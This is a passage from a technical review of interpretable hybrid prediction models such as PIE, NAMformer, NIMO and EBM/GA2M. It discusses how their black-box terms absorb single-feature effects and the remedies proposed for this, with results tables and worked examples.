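| CASP | 45,730 | 10 | 0.361 | 0.359 | 0.495 | 0.681 | 0.782 | 0.718 |
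| CBM | 11,934 | 14 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Gridp | 10,000 | 13 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.059 | 0.217 | 0.286 | 0.354 |
| Energyp | 19,735 | 25 | 0.420 | 0.448 | 0.653 | 0.833 | 0.856 | 0.856 |
| Parkinson's | 5,875 | 21 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.076 | 0.099 | 0.093 |
| Crime | 2,215 | 120 | 0.143 | 0.077 | 0.268 | 0.091 | 0.540 | 0.114 |
| Blog | 26,199 | 280 | 0.371 | 0.492 | 0.771 | 0.595 | 0.978 | 0.611 |

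PIE matched or beat every model other than XGBoost on all eight datasets. It came within 0.002 of XGBoost on four of them and had a lower error on crime. XGBoost did better on wine, energyp and especially blog, where it explained 63% of the variation and PIE explained 51%. The journal version's summary, "comparable to black-box accuracy", is fair for most of these datasets but generous for blog.

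PIE's margins over EBM and NAM are harder to interpret. A NAM can represent any linear model, so with good training it should rarely do much worse than the lasso, but it did on wine, crime and blog. EBM fits single-feature curves, as the GAM does, but its error on crime was almost three times the GAM's. Overfitting or unsuitable settings probably explain part of these results. The GAM and XGBoost are more informative comparisons. PIE's lead over the GAM on crime, 0.077 against 0.091, is smaller than either model's standard deviation across folds, which is about 0.03.

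### How much the additive part explains

The π-score measures how much of PIE's accuracy comes from its readable part:

π-score = R²(g) / R²(f)

The numerator uses the additive part alone as the prediction, and the denominator uses the whole model. A purely additive model scores 1, and Wang and colleagues assign XGBoost a score of 0. PIE's average scores ranged from 1.00 on CBM to 0.20 on energyp, where the additive part alone explained 11% of the variation and the whole model explained 55%.

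In one Parkinson's prediction that Wang and colleagues display, the crust value is only 0.011 and the patient's motor score supplies most of the total. The outcome is a symptom severity score that depends largely on movement problems, so one curve can account for most of the prediction. That example fits the hypothesis that the black box adds only nuance. A score of 0.20 doesn't. This could be because the data contain strong interactions, or because the trees learned single-feature effects that the curves could have represented.

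The separately fitted GAM helps to tell these apart because it shows how much single-feature curves can explain without trees. Dividing its R² by PIE's R² gives the share of PIE's R² that the curves could have explained alone. Wang and colleagues do not report this ratio. It is calculated here from the preprint's five-fold averages, so it may differ slightly from the average of the per-fold ratios.

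| Dataset | R² of PIE | R² of a separate GAM | GAM's share of PIE's R² | PIE's π-score (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.68 (0.03) |
| CASP | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.48 (0.03) |
| CBM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 (0.00) |
| Gridp | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.82 (0.01) |
| Energyp | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.20 (0.07) |
| Parkinson's | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.90 (0.00) |
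| Crime | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.24 (0.24) |
| Blog | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.47 (0.10) |

On wine, CASP, CBM and gridp, the additive part explains about as much as a separate GAM would, so the trees mostly add what a GAM could not explain. On CASP, their contribution is half of what PIE explains, so calling it nuance understates it.

Crime is the opposite case. A GAM alone would reach 98% of PIE's R², but PIE attributes only 24% to its curves. The π-score varied greatly between folds, so the average is imprecise, but chance variation cannot explain this gap, because five numbers with a mean of 0.235 and a standard deviation of 0.238 cannot include one above about 0.71. On blog the corresponding figures are 80% and 47%, and the same reasoning rules out a π-score above about 0.67 in any fold.

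Wang and colleagues take low π-scores to mean that readable models cannot predict the outcome well, so that PIE "has to rely heavily on gradient boosting", and give energyp as an example. This explanation also fits wine and CASP, and it is consistent with the high scores on CBM, gridp and Parkinson's, where readable models do predict well. It doesn't fit crime, where the score is low even though the GAM is nearly as accurate as PIE, and it explains only part of the low score on blog.

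Even on energyp, part of what looks like interaction may be single-feature effects with a shape that splines can't follow. EBM's π-score there is 0.79 and its R² is 0.35, so its single-feature terms explain about 27% of the variation, compared with 17% for the GAM and 11% for PIE's curves. EBM builds its curves from trees, which can jump where a spline has to bend smoothly. With curves like that, single features could have supplied about half of PIE's R² instead of a fifth.

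Wang and colleagues also tested the additive part on its own. They conjectured that training it alongside the trees would improve it, because the trees would capture the nuances and the curves could follow the main trends without overfitting. They found the extracted curves "highly competitive" and suggested that users who want full transparency could discard the trees. Their results support this on wine, CASP, CBM and gridp, where the curves' error was within 0.01 of the GAM's. On the other four datasets, the curves had higher error than the GAM: 0.891 against 0.833 on energyp, 0.107 against 0.076 on Parkinson's, 0.756 against 0.595 on blog, and 0.778 against 0.091 on crime. On crime, the curves alone explain 22% of the variation, whereas a GAM fitted from scratch explains 91%.

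### Why the trees learn single-feature effects

The house example shows how the additive part can lose single-feature effects to the trees. If λ₁ is 60 and the loss is squared error, each update pulls a coefficient 30 towards zero, so the first pass gives 45 for size and 20 for location, instead of 75 and 50. The residual then contains 30 of the size effect and 30 of the location effect, as well as the interaction of 25. If the trees have no penalty and ν = 1, a single tree with four leaves fits all of this, and the model predicts every price exactly.

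In the next round, the curves fit only what the tree has not fit. The penalty shrinks them again, and another tree fits what remains.

| Training | Size coefficient | Location coefficient | π-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ₁ = 0, after round 1 | 75 | 50 | 0.93 |
| λ₁ = 60, after round 1 | 45 | 20 | 0.72 |
| λ₁ = 60, after round 2 | 15 | 0 | 0.23 |
| λ₁ = 60, after round 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Once the tree is added, all four models make the same perfect predictions. The interaction accounts for only 7% of the variation, but in the last model a reader would see two flat curves and a black box.

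Real training is slower. With ν = 0.05, each tree corrects a twentieth of the residual, and the size curve takes about 30 rounds to disappear. The trees gain as much of the size effect as the curve loses, so the error in that effect stays constant and doesn't reveal the shift. A leaf penalty stops the process only if the penalty for an extra leaf exceeds the reduction that leaf brings in the rest of the objective. In the objective, therefore, only the balance between λ₁ and λ₂ determines whether the curve or the trees represent a single-feature effect.

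The way trees grow makes the problem worse. The usual method picks each question for the error it removes by itself, so the first question in a tree will find any strong single-feature effect that the curves have left behind. The method has much more trouble finding a pure interaction, and in the balanced ±25 pattern no first question reduces the error at all. The penalty on leaves also favours single-feature effects, since a step in one feature needs two leaves and an interaction needs at least three. Wang and colleagues correctly note that J₂ restrains the contribution from interactions, but it can remove a weak interaction from κ while leaving a main effect there.

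Tuning does not correct this either, because Wang and colleagues chose λ₁ and λ₂ for the models in the main comparison by predictive accuracy alone, and accuracy cannot distinguish between the rows of the table above. On the crime dataset, with 120 features and only about 1,800 training cases per fold, a strong penalty on the curves would be a natural result of such tuning. That would explain the low π-score, though the preprint does not report the chosen values.

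### Limiting the curves to eight features

A list of 280 contributions is hard to read even if all are exact. Wang and colleagues therefore also selected the most accurate model among those with at most eight nonzero curves. With the interaction term and the total, a reader has at most ten numbers to read. In a separate survey, they studied how easily 57 people read such lists. The journal version makes this sparsity constraint part of PIE, so that users can adjust it to their field.

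| Dataset | RPE of PIE | RPE of sparse PIE | π-score of PIE | π-score of sparse PIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 0.519 | 0.519 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| CASP | 0.359 | 0.382 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| CBM | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gridp | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.82 | 0.33 |
| Energyp | 0.448 | 0.451 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Parkinson's | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Crime | 0.077 | 0.065 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
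| Blog | 0.492 | 0.503 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Sparsity barely reduces accuracy. The largest increase in error is 0.023, on CASP. But the limit applies only to the curves. On gridp the error stays at 0.045 while the π-score falls from 0.82 to 0.33. The sparse model's curves explain about 32% of the variation, although a GAM explains 78%. Features without a curve can affect the prediction only through the trees, so the trees must now model their single-feature effects. This is the clearest evidence in the preprint that κ contains more than interactions. It also shows that accuracy does little to constrain how the prediction is divided between curves and trees, since two models with the same error differ by 0.49 in π-score.

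On energyp, the eight curves account for only 6% of what the sparse model explains, so the short list of feature contributions that a reader sees has very little to do with the model's accuracy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that users have to trade the π-score against the number of features they are willing to read. Crime is an exception, where the sparse model had both a lower error and a higher π-score. Its π-score had a standard deviation of 0.40 across folds, so the improvement may be due to chance. Still, tuning for accuracy selected an unrestricted model that was less readable on average and no more accurate on the test data.

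### A share for each prediction

The π-score describes a whole dataset and cannot show whose predictions depend on the black box. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, compute a share for each person. They fit a logistic regression, the usual scorecard in consumer lending, and then train boosted trees on its errors. They combine the two as p + αr, where p is the scorecard's probability, r is the trees' output, and the weight α is larger when p is close to 50%. They then recalibrate the resulting probabilities.

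The hybrid was about as accurate as XGBoost. Kanziga and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. On a Taiwanese credit-default dataset, the hybrid reached 0.776, 0.057 above logistic regression and 0.001 above XGBoost. On a survey of bank-account ownership in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda, it reached 0.869, 0.015 above logistic regression and 0.004 below XGBoost.

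Their interpretability ratio for one prediction is

ρ = |p| / (|p| + |αr|)

They call a prediction fully interpretable if ρ is at least 0.9 and "ML-driven" if it is below 0.7. For ML-driven predictions, they apply TreeSHAP to the trees alone, so the scorecard's part of the explanation stays exact.

In the African survey, rural respondents fell into the ML-driven group 18 percentage points more often than urban ones. The gap was 32 points between people with at most primary education and people with more, and 22 points between Ugandans and Kenyans. Men and women hardly differed. A single score for the whole dataset would not show these gaps.

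But the ratio depends heavily on the scorecard's probability. Suppose the trees add 0.05 to a prediction. If the scorecard gives 0.90, ρ is 0.95 and the prediction counts as fully interpretable, but if it gives 0.10, ρ is 0.67 and the prediction counts as ML-driven. Kanziga and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and note that swapping the labels "yes" and "no" would also change the ratio. In their survey data, "yes" means owning an account, so groups with fewer accounts tend to get low scorecard probabilities and hence low ratios, even if the trees correct everyone's prediction by the same amount. The formula probably accounts for some of the gap between rural and urban respondents.

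## Keeping the black-box term from absorbing single-feature effects

PIE's trees can take over a feature's effect without changing any prediction. The same can happen in any model whose readable part and flexible term share features. For any one-feature functions a₁, …, a_D,

Σ f_j(x_j) + κ(x) = Σ [f_j(x_j) − a_j(x_j)] + [κ(x) + Σ a_j(x_j)]

If κ is flexible enough, the model can learn either side, and choosing a_j = f_j leaves the additive part empty. Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2021) describe this problem in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression* for a linear regression joined to a neural network. The network can also learn linear effects, and then it is unclear how much of a feature's effect the regression coefficient shows. The ambiguity doesn't affect predictions, but it can move most of the explanation out of the readable part, as happened with PIE's curves on the crime data.

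Researchers have proposed several remedies, and the feature contributions don't mean the same thing under each of them.

### Projecting out the overlap

The last step of a neural network is usually a weighted sum. The last hidden layer turns each case into a list of numbers, and the output adds them up with weights γ. With one row per case, these lists form a matrix U, and the network's output is Uγ. Let X be the matrix of everything the additive part can use: a constant, one column for each straight line, and several columns of spline functions for each curve. Rügamer and colleagues replace U with

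Ũ = (I − P_X)U, where P_X = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

Multiplying by P_X gives the least-squares fit of each column of U on X, so Ũ contains only the residuals from that fit. The prediction becomes Xw + Ũγ. On the training data, the network's term can no longer contain anything the additive part could represent, and Rügamer and colleagues prove that this makes the additive part identifiable.

With squared error and no penalty, the result is even stronger, because the loss splits into two separate pieces:

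‖y − Xw − Ũγ‖² = ‖P_X y − Xw‖² + ‖(I − P_X)y − Ũγ‖²

The coefficients w appear only in the first piece, so the best w is exactly the one a regression without any network would give. For other losses, such as the logistic loss, the two are only approximately equal.

Rügamer and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated datasets of 1,500 cases, with normally distributed outcomes at three noise levels, yes-or-no outcomes and counts. Each dataset had ten features, distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The outcome depended on a linear and a nonlinear effect of each feature, plus the product of all ten. The network had two hidden layers and received all ten features. The fitted curves followed the true ones except at the highest noise level, where the signal's variance was at most 4% of the noise variance and the curves overfitted.

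So the network did not absorb the single-feature effects, although it could have learned them. But this is a weak test of what happens when interactions are strong, because the network had almost no interaction to learn. The product of ten such features has a variance of (1/3)¹⁰, or a standard deviation of 0.004, while even the least noisy normal setting had noise with a standard deviation of 0.1.

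The same group's software package, *deepregression* (Rügamer, Kolb and colleagues, 2021), inserts the projection automatically whenever a network and the additive part share features. The network's output layer must then be linear, because a nonlinear output could reintroduce what the projection removed.

### Moving the overlap after training

*A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks* (Rügamer, 2023) describes the drawbacks of projecting during training. Networks normally train on small batches of cases, and the software recomputes P_X for each batch. If X has 40 independent columns and a batch has 32 cases, X can fit any values in the batch perfectly, so the projection removes the network's term entirely. A case's prediction also depends on which other cases share its batch, although switching off the projection after training solves that. Training takes longer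 too, and in Rügamer's simulations the number of extra iterations grew with the number of features.

His alternative is to train the model without any constraint and separate the parts afterwards. Regress the network's output on X, add the resulting coefficients to w, and subtract the fitted values from the network's term:

α = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀUγ

w ← w + α

Uγ ← Uγ − Xα

The step adds Xα to one part and subtracts it from the other, so no prediction changes. It is the regression counterpart of purifying a table by moving its row and column averages into the main effects. It takes little computation because one pass through the data in batches is enough to accumulate XᵀX and XᵀUγ exactly.

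In one set of simulations, the true coefficients ranged from −2.5 to 2.5, with an average absolute value of about 1.5. Without correction, the typical error of the fitted coefficients was above 1.5 in most settings, so they were hardly better than guessing zero for every coefficient. Both kinds of projection recovered the coefficients well, though training sometimes went wrong when it included the projection.

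The larger difference was in accuracy. The table gives the squared error with the larger networks, averaged over ten splits of each dataset. The GAM has no network, and the plain network has no additive part.

| Dataset | GAM | Plain network | Projection during training | Projection after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 119 | 22 | 113 | 14 |
| Concrete | 7.1 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 140 | 63 | 120 | 57 |
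| Energy | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Forest fires | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Yacht | 3.0 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |

On four of the six datasets, projecting during training removed most or all of the benefit of having a network. On the airfoil data, Rügamer found that the model had effectively become a GAM with almost no network term. In principle, the constraint shouldn't reduce what the model can represent as long as there are more cases than columns, so the problem must arise in training. Projecting after training avoids it.

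Smoothing splines, unlike straight lines, are fitted with a penalty on wiggliness. If the correction used an unpenalised regression on the spline columns, it would move too much of the network's output, including noise, into the additive part. Rügamer therefore applies the same penalty in the correction, or fits a GAM to the network's output.

He also applied the method to about 120 million records of US flights, with arrival delay as the outcome. Most curves barely changed, but the effects of scheduled departure and arrival time grew noticeably, which means the network had absorbed part of them.

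### Repairing a fitted PIE

The post-hoc step does not require a neural network. It needs only an additive part, a second term and a set of cases, so it should also work on PIE. This is an inference from the algebra, and Wang and colleagues did not test it.

After one round of training with λ₁ = 60, the tree in the second house model contains 30 of each single-feature effect as well as the interaction of 25 (values are in thousands). Regressing the tree's output on size and location, coded as +1 and −1, gives a coefficient of 30 for each.

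| House | Tree output | Part that moves to the curves | Part that stays in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good location, big | 85 | 60 | 25 |
| Good location, small | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Bad location, big | −25 | 0 | −25 |
| Bad location, small | −35 | −60 | 25 |

The additive coefficients rise from 45 and 20 to 75 and 50, and the π-score rises from 0.72 to 0.93, but every predicted price stays the same. The step would work just as well on the model from round 3, whose curves were completely flat.

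On real data, spline columns in X could remove only smooth effects from the trees, so sudden jumps in a single feature would remain. Columns made of steps at the trees' own split points would remove those too. The repair would also bring back features that the group lasso had removed. A user who wants at most eight curves could project onto those eight features alone, but the single-feature effects of all the others would then remain in the black box. With 120 features and five spline functions each, X would have 600 columns, so the regression would need its own penalty.

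After the repair, the additive part is the best approximation to the model's predictions that X allows on the chosen cases. When features are dependent, it can therefore assign a contribution to a feature the model never used, like the stand-in x₃ in the earlier AND example.

### Training the two parts separately

Another way to protect the additive part is to train it as if the black box did not exist. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) calls this isolation. The paper deals mostly with concepts, which are properties a person can name, such as "round", computed by a model from an image or text. A readable model predicts from the concepts, and a residual adds whatever they miss. In tabular data, the features can serve as the concepts.

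Isolation requires that training the whole model and then deleting the residual gives the same readable model as training that model alone. Joint training breaks this rule, because each update of the readable part depends on what the residual already predicts. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of recognising apples. If texture is an easier clue than roundness and size, the residual fits the data quickly through texture, and the readable part stops learning. They prevent this by using two losses:

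- for the readable part g: L(g(x), y)
- for the residual κ: L(stop[g(x)] + κ(x), y)

The stop operator treats g(x) as a fixed number, so training the residual can't change g. Kanziga and colleagues also train the interpretable part of their credit-scoring hybrid first.

With squared error and no penalty, isolation and projection give the same additive part, an ordinary additive fit to the outcomes. With a penalty they differ. In the house example with λ₁ = 60, an isolated additive part stays at 45 and 20, so the π-score stays at 0.72 instead of falling to zero as it does in joint training. But the tree still absorbs the 30 that the penalty removed from each effect. A projection afterwards could return those amounts to the additive part.

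Isolation loses the possible benefit of joint training. PIE's results suggest this loss is small, since its jointly trained curves did not clearly beat a separate GAM on any dataset.

Barbiero and colleagues draw a much bigger conclusion, that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is "an artefact of model design". Their main evidence comes from small language models trained on simple stories, with 623 concepts available to the readable part. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word, so lower is better. Concepts alone gave a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary opaque model. Adding an isolated residual closed most of the gap, and switching it off returned perplexity to about the level of concepts alone.

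This supports the claim only in a narrow sense. A model can contain a readable part and still predict well, but this is true however poor the readable part is, because an unrestricted residual can learn everything that part misses. A PIE model with flat curves and perfect predictions would also satisfy the claim. In the language models, an unreadable residual restored the accuracy. The trade-off therefore remains, but it appears in the size of the residual instead of the accuracy of the whole model.

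The same experiments do give some evidence that the residual needs to be constrained. When Barbiero and colleagues changed a concept by hand, the average effect on the next word was about a third as large with an unconstrained residual as with concepts alone. The effect was about twice as large in their isolated design as in the unconstrained one. However, the isolated design was also trained with a "consistency" term that encourages the whole model to respond to a changed concept as the readable part does, so isolation may not explain all of the difference.

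Consistency doesn't apply well to PIE. A language model's residual takes the text as input, so a researcher can change a concept without changing the residual's input, but PIE's trees take the features themselves as input. A feature's effect would exactly match its curve only if the trees didn't use that feature, and then they couldn't represent any interaction that involves it.

### Switching terms off at random

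Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, take a different approach with NAMformer, a transformer for tabular data with an additive part. A transformer first converts each feature into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its value. Its later layers mix the embeddings so that features can interact. NAMformer copies each embedding before any mixing and passes it to a one-layer network of its own, whose output is the feature's contribution. The prediction is the sum of a constant, these contributions and the transformer's output G:

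g(E[y | x]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + G(x₁, …, x_J)

Thielmann and colleagues compared the model with a plain transformer and found no clear loss of accuracy. The extra networks are small, adding fewer than 5,000 parameters on every dataset in that comparison.

To stop G from absorbing everything, they use feature dropout. During training, each of the feature networks and the transformer's output drops out of the sum at random, with a probability of 0.1 in their simulations. If everything except feature k's network is missing, that network has to predict the outcome alone, and the best it can do under squared error is the average outcome at each value of the feature, E[y | x_k]. Thielmann and colleagues take this average as the true effect and derive the bound

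E[L(β₀ + f_k(x_k), E[y | x_k])] ≤ R(2 − p_k) ≤ 2R

where L is the loss, R is the expected loss under dropout, and p_k is the probability that only feature k's network survives.

The bound is too loose to guarantee much, because R includes random noise and all other variation that feature k cannot predict, which raises the limit on the curve's error. For squared error, Thielmann and colleagues give a version that subtracts this irreducible part, but the 2R version does not. Suppose the outcome has a variance of 1, feature k accounts for 0.1 of it, and R is 0.3. The bound then allows an error of up to 0.6, even though a flat curve has an error of only 0.1.

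The bound also in effect assumes that the loss with only feature k present is about twice the average loss over the dropout patterns, which is nearly the conclusion itself. Without that assumption, the derivation divides by p_k, the probability that only feature k is present. If terms drop out independently, p_k is about 0.0009 with three features and about one in a billion with nine, so the model hardly ever trains in the state the argument depends on.

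Dropout probably works because of a more common state, in which the transformer is dropped and all the feature networks are kept. With nine features, this happens in about 4% of training steps. The feature networks then form an ordinary additive model, and the prediction loses any effect that only the transformer has learned.

But dropout also rewards keeping an effect in two places. Suppose again that terms drop out independently, that the features are independent and that the loss is squared error. If either the feature's network or the transformer contains the whole effect, the expected loss from dropout is 10% of that effect's variance. If each contains half, the expected loss is 5.5%, because one half usually survives when the other is missing. The best solution for this loss is therefore close to an even split, with about half of every single-feature effect inside the black box. The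 loss doesn't favour the feature networks, though real training may, since they are simpler and could learn faster.

Thielmann and colleagues tested how well models recover single-feature functions, using simulated data with 25,000 cases. The outcome was the sum of known single-feature functions, the product of the features, and random noise. They scored each estimated curve by its R² against the true function. In the table, Hi-NAM is a NAM with an extra network that takes all the features as input.

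| Model | 3 effects | 6 effects | 9 effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAM | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| EBM | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| NAM | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Hi-NAM | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| NAMformer, binned inputs | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

With two other input encodings, NAMformer scored between 0.60 and 0.92 across all the simulations. Thielmann and colleagues conclude that it accurately finds single-feature effects even when interactions are strong.

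This warrants caution. The features were independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the product of nine such features has a standard deviation of only 0.007, so the interaction was weak. A GAM with over 17,000 training cases should then recover smooth curves almost exactly unless the noise is enormous. Its score of 0.30 suggests that the measure penalises something besides a wrong shape, perhaps a constant offset between the estimated and true curves. An R² of around 0.8 is also compatible with the black-box term absorbing much of a feature's effect, since a curve with the right shape but half the right height scores 0.75.

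The target also has a problem that doesn't appear when features are independent. Like Hoeffding's formula, the average outcome given a feature credits that feature with the effects of others correlated with it. Suppose the outcome is x₁, and x₁ and x₂ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. The target contributions then add up to x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the transformer has to subtract 0.5x₂. The black-box term would therefore contain a correction for double counting, even though there is no interaction.

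### Putting interactions inside the coefficients

NIMO, which Xu, Negri and Roth (2025), in *NIMO*, introduced, has no separate leftover term. It starts from a linear regression and lets the other features change each coefficient:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ x_j β_j (1 + g_j(x₋ⱼ)), with g_j(0) = 0

Here x₋ⱼ means all features except j, and a neural network computes the corrections g_j. Xu and colleagues standardise every feature to have a mean of 0. When all the other features are at their means, the correction for feature j is therefore zero and the slope is β_j. This slope is the marginal effect at the mean, a common summary in statistics.

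In practice, one network computes all the corrections. Its input is the case with feature j set to zero and a code identifying that feature. The model then subtracts the network's output for an all-zero case. For any given network, the best β can be computed in closed form, as in ridge regression. Xu and colleagues insert that solution into the loss, so gradient descent only trains the network.

With 200 training cases and 50 features, NIMO had a squared error of 0.38 on simulated data, against 1.74 for the next best method and 13.1 for the lasso. It also recovered the true coefficients, including the zeros. The simulated data had the same form as the model, so this shows that the training works when the model is right. Hiding feature j from its own correction was essential, because without that restriction the coefficients no longer matched the true slopes.

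NIMO can't model a nonlinear effect of a single feature, because the correction for each feature can't depend on that feature. For example, it fails on y = x₁² + x₂² + x₃². Adding squared columns fixes the predictions, but then β_j no longer describes the effect of changing the feature alone, since you can't change x while holding x² fixed.

The convention at the mean gives β_j a clear meaning but doesn't determine the contributions for individual cases. In the second house model, with size and location coded as +1 or −1, the price in thousands is 250 + 75 × size + 50 × location + 25 × size × location. NIMO can put the interaction into the coefficient of size or into that of location. For the big house in the good location, putting it into size gives contributions of 100 for size and 50 for location, while putting it into location gives 75 for each. Both choices satisfy the convention and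 predict every price exactly.

Even β_j can be uncertain when there are no cases near the mean. No house has a location of 0, so a flexible correction could be zero there and take any values at +1 and −1. With such a correction, a size coefficient of 60 would fit all four prices as well as one of 75. The problem is less severe with numerical features, but when there are many of them, few cases are close to average on all of them.

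Ranking features by the size of β_j, the slope at the mean, can also give a different order from ranking them by their contributions as a whole. In Xu and colleagues' model of Boston house prices, access to main roads ranked first by the size of β_j but fifth by SHAP values. The share of low-status residents ranked fourth by the size of β_j and first by SHAP values.

### What a contribution means under each remedy

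For squared error without penalties, projection and isolation both produce the best additive fit. NAMformer is designed to estimate the average outcome given each feature, and NIMO gives a slope at the average case. Three functions show how much these can differ. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and each curve is shifted to average zero.

| Function | Best additive fit | Average outcome given the feature | Slope at the mean |
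|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, with correlation 0.5 | x₁ for the first feature, nothing for the second | x₁ for the first, 0.5x₂ for the second | 1 and 0 |
| x₁x₂², with independent features | x₁ for the first, nothing for the second | x₁ for the first, nothing for the second | 0 and 0 |
| x₁x₂, with correlation 0.5 | 0.4(x² − 1) for each | 0.5(x² − 1) for each | 0 and 0 |

In the second row, raising x₁ by one unit raises the prediction by 1 on average over all cases, but doesn't change the prediction for the average case. Both figures are correct. The average over cases is more useful for studying how predictions vary in a population, and the slope at the mean is more useful for describing a typical case. The column for the average outcome describes groups, such as everyone with a certain level of education, and also reflects whatever else those people have in common.

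Even a perfect split leaves a remainder at least as large as the function's interactions. For x₁x₂², interactions account for two-thirds of the variance, so the best additive part explains only one-third.

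## Replacing the black-box term with named feature pairs

Projection and isolation protect the feature contributions, but they leave the interactions in a term that nobody can read. A GA2M replaces that term with functions of two named features:

f(x) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

The second sum includes only selected pairs of features. *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) introduced this design, and the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM) is its most widely used implementation.

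### Building the model

Training starts with the single-feature curves. The software sorts each numerical feature's values into up to 256 bins with roughly equal numbers of cases. It then boosts one feature at a time, in round-robin order. It fits a very small tree to the current residuals using only the first feature, adds a scaled-down copy of the tree to that feature's curve, and moves on to the next feature. After the last feature, it returns to the first and repeats the cycle until the error stops falling. Because each tree uses one feature, the sum of a feature's trees is its shape function, which looks like a staircase. EBM repeats the training on resampled versions of the data and averages the results. According to *Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (2023), this smooths the curves and provides confidence intervals for them.

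The software then holds the curves fixed while it fits pair terms to what they leave unexplained. A function of size and location can also represent any effect of size alone, so fitting everything at once would create the same ambiguity as PIE's trees. Fitting the curves first lets them capture single-feature effects before the pair terms can, but it does not fully remove the ambiguity. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) notes that a feature's apparent effect can still change when pair terms enter the model, which is why some users purify the terms afterwards.

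With d features there are d(d − 1)/2 possible pairs, or 190 for 20 features. To rank them cheaply, Lou and colleagues devised a screen called FAST. For each pair, it cuts the range of both features once, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the best. If quadrant r contains n_r cases whose residuals add up to S_r, the squared error falls by

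Σ S_r² / n_r

and the largest such reduction is the pair's score.

FAST is quick because it only has to add up the residuals in one of the four quadrants. Let T be the sum of all residuals, A the sum to the left of the vertical cut, B the sum below the horizontal cut, and q the sum in the lower-left quadrant. The other three quadrants then sum to A − q, B − q and T − A − B + q. Running totals give q for every position of the cuts, so FAST can score a pair in a single pass through the data.

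In the second house model, the curves leave residuals (in thousands) of +25 for the big house in the good location and the small house in the bad one, and −25 for the other two. With one house of each kind, the four quadrants reduce the total squared error from 2,500 to zero.

An ordinary tree, like PIE's trees, would have trouble with this pattern because no single cut reduces the error. Lou and colleagues therefore build pair terms from trees with three cuts. The first cut is on one feature, and each side of it then gets its own cut on the other feature. The search tries every position for the first cut, then repeats this with the features swapped and keeps the better tree. These trees add up to a table over the bins of both features, which the software plots as a heat map. The colour at each point shows how much the pair adds to the prediction.

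### Limiting the number of pairs

Ideally, the software would add the best pair, refit the whole model and rank the remaining pairs again. Lou and colleagues found that this takes too much computation on large datasets, so they rank all pairs once and fit the top K together. Koike (2026) reports in *BAM* that the EBM software sets K to five times the number of features by default. With 20 features, the model includes 100 of the 190 pairs, and a reader has 20 curves and 100 heat maps to inspect.

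A long list of candidates also makes false discoveries more likely. Lou and colleagues tested FAST on random functions with known interactions, using a score that equals 1 when every true pair ranks above every false one. With 10 features (45 pairs) and a million cases, the score was usually 1. With 100 features (4,950 pairs), FAST needed about a million cases to exceed 0.7, and it did poorly when there were fewer cases than pairs. On a standard test function with 11 true pairs and 10,000 cases, FAST put ten of the true pairs at the top of its list in about ten seconds. Grove, a more accurate method, found all 11 but took almost a week.

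Correlated features produce false pairs as well. If x₁ interacts with x₂, and x₆ is highly correlated with x₁, then x₂ and x₆ appear to interact too. Lou and colleagues tested this case with a correlation of 0.95. FAST selected the false pair, but its weight fell quickly during boosting because the true pair was also in the model and explained the same residuals better. The false pair loses weight in this way only if FAST also selects the true pair.

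A good ranking of feature pairs matters more when the model includes only a small share of them. On a telecommunications dataset with 49 attributes, Lou and colleagues included 1,000 of fewer than 1,200 possible pairs, so the ranking made little difference. The error was 21.6 with no pairs, 11.4 with random pairs and 10.6 with pairs chosen by FAST. On a dataset with about 5,000 features and over 12 million possible pairs, adding 1,000 random pairs reduced the error rate from 4.0% to 3.5%, while adding 1,000 pairs chosen by FAST reduced it to 2.9%. Pair terms can therefore improve predictions, but 1,000 heat maps are too many for a person to read.

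### The pneumonia model

The best-known GA2M grew out of a medical project in the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. But a system that learned readable rules from the same kind of data learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to send people with asthma home would have put them in danger. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned it too. They knew how to correct for asthma, but they didn't know what similar patterns the networks might contain, so they chose logistic regression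 instead.

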